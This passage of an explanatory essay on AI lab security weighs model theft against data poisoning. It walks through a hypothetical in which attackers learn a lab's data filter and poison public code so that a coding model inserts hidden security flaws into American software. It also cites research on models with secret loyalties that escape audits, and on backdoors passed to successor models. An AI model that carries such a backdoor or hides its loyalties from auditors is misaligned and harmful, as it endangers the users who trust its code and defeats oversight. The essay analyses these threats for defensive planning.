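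These difficulties all depend on somebody noticing the sabotage, and the strongest argument against putting theft first is that nobody may notice. Banerjee and Aarne imagine such a case in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and flood public repositories with poisoned data that passes the filter. The next coding model then adds subtle security flaws whenever it recognizes American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and the company discovers the backdoor nine months later. By then nobody can separate safe code from unsafe, and the victims have to rewrite years of work.

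In this scenario the backdoor does more damage than a theft might, because it reaches every customer who trusts the model. The enclave's limit on outgoing traffic does not prevent it, because a flawed line of code is no longer than a sound one and can pass through even the slowest link in an ordinary answer.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the evidence on its likelihood is mixed. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train openly available models to have hidden loyalties that escape audits based only on the model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker without a trigger, though they expect this may soon change. The pretraining experiment did not demonstrate a complete attack, because its backdoors never had to survive post-training. Banerjee argues in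 a separate essay that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, so the absence of known disasters is weak reassurance.

A company gains little by reversing the link, even if it fears a backdoor more than theft. An outward link would stop an intruder from reaching the enclave over the network and would let the logs out. But a company that trains a model has to bring the training data in somehow, and the 250 poisoned documents would arrive just as easily on a courier's disk. The company would lose its protection against theft and still have the poisoned data. A company worried about a backdoor would do better to spend more on screening, audits and clean copies than to reverse the link.

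The danger grows when a model helps to build other models. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft with one main customer in mind, an AI company close to automating its own research. If a backdoored model there selects the training data or writes the training code for its successor, it could pass the backdoor on. Restoring the first model's weights would not remove the backdoor from the successor.
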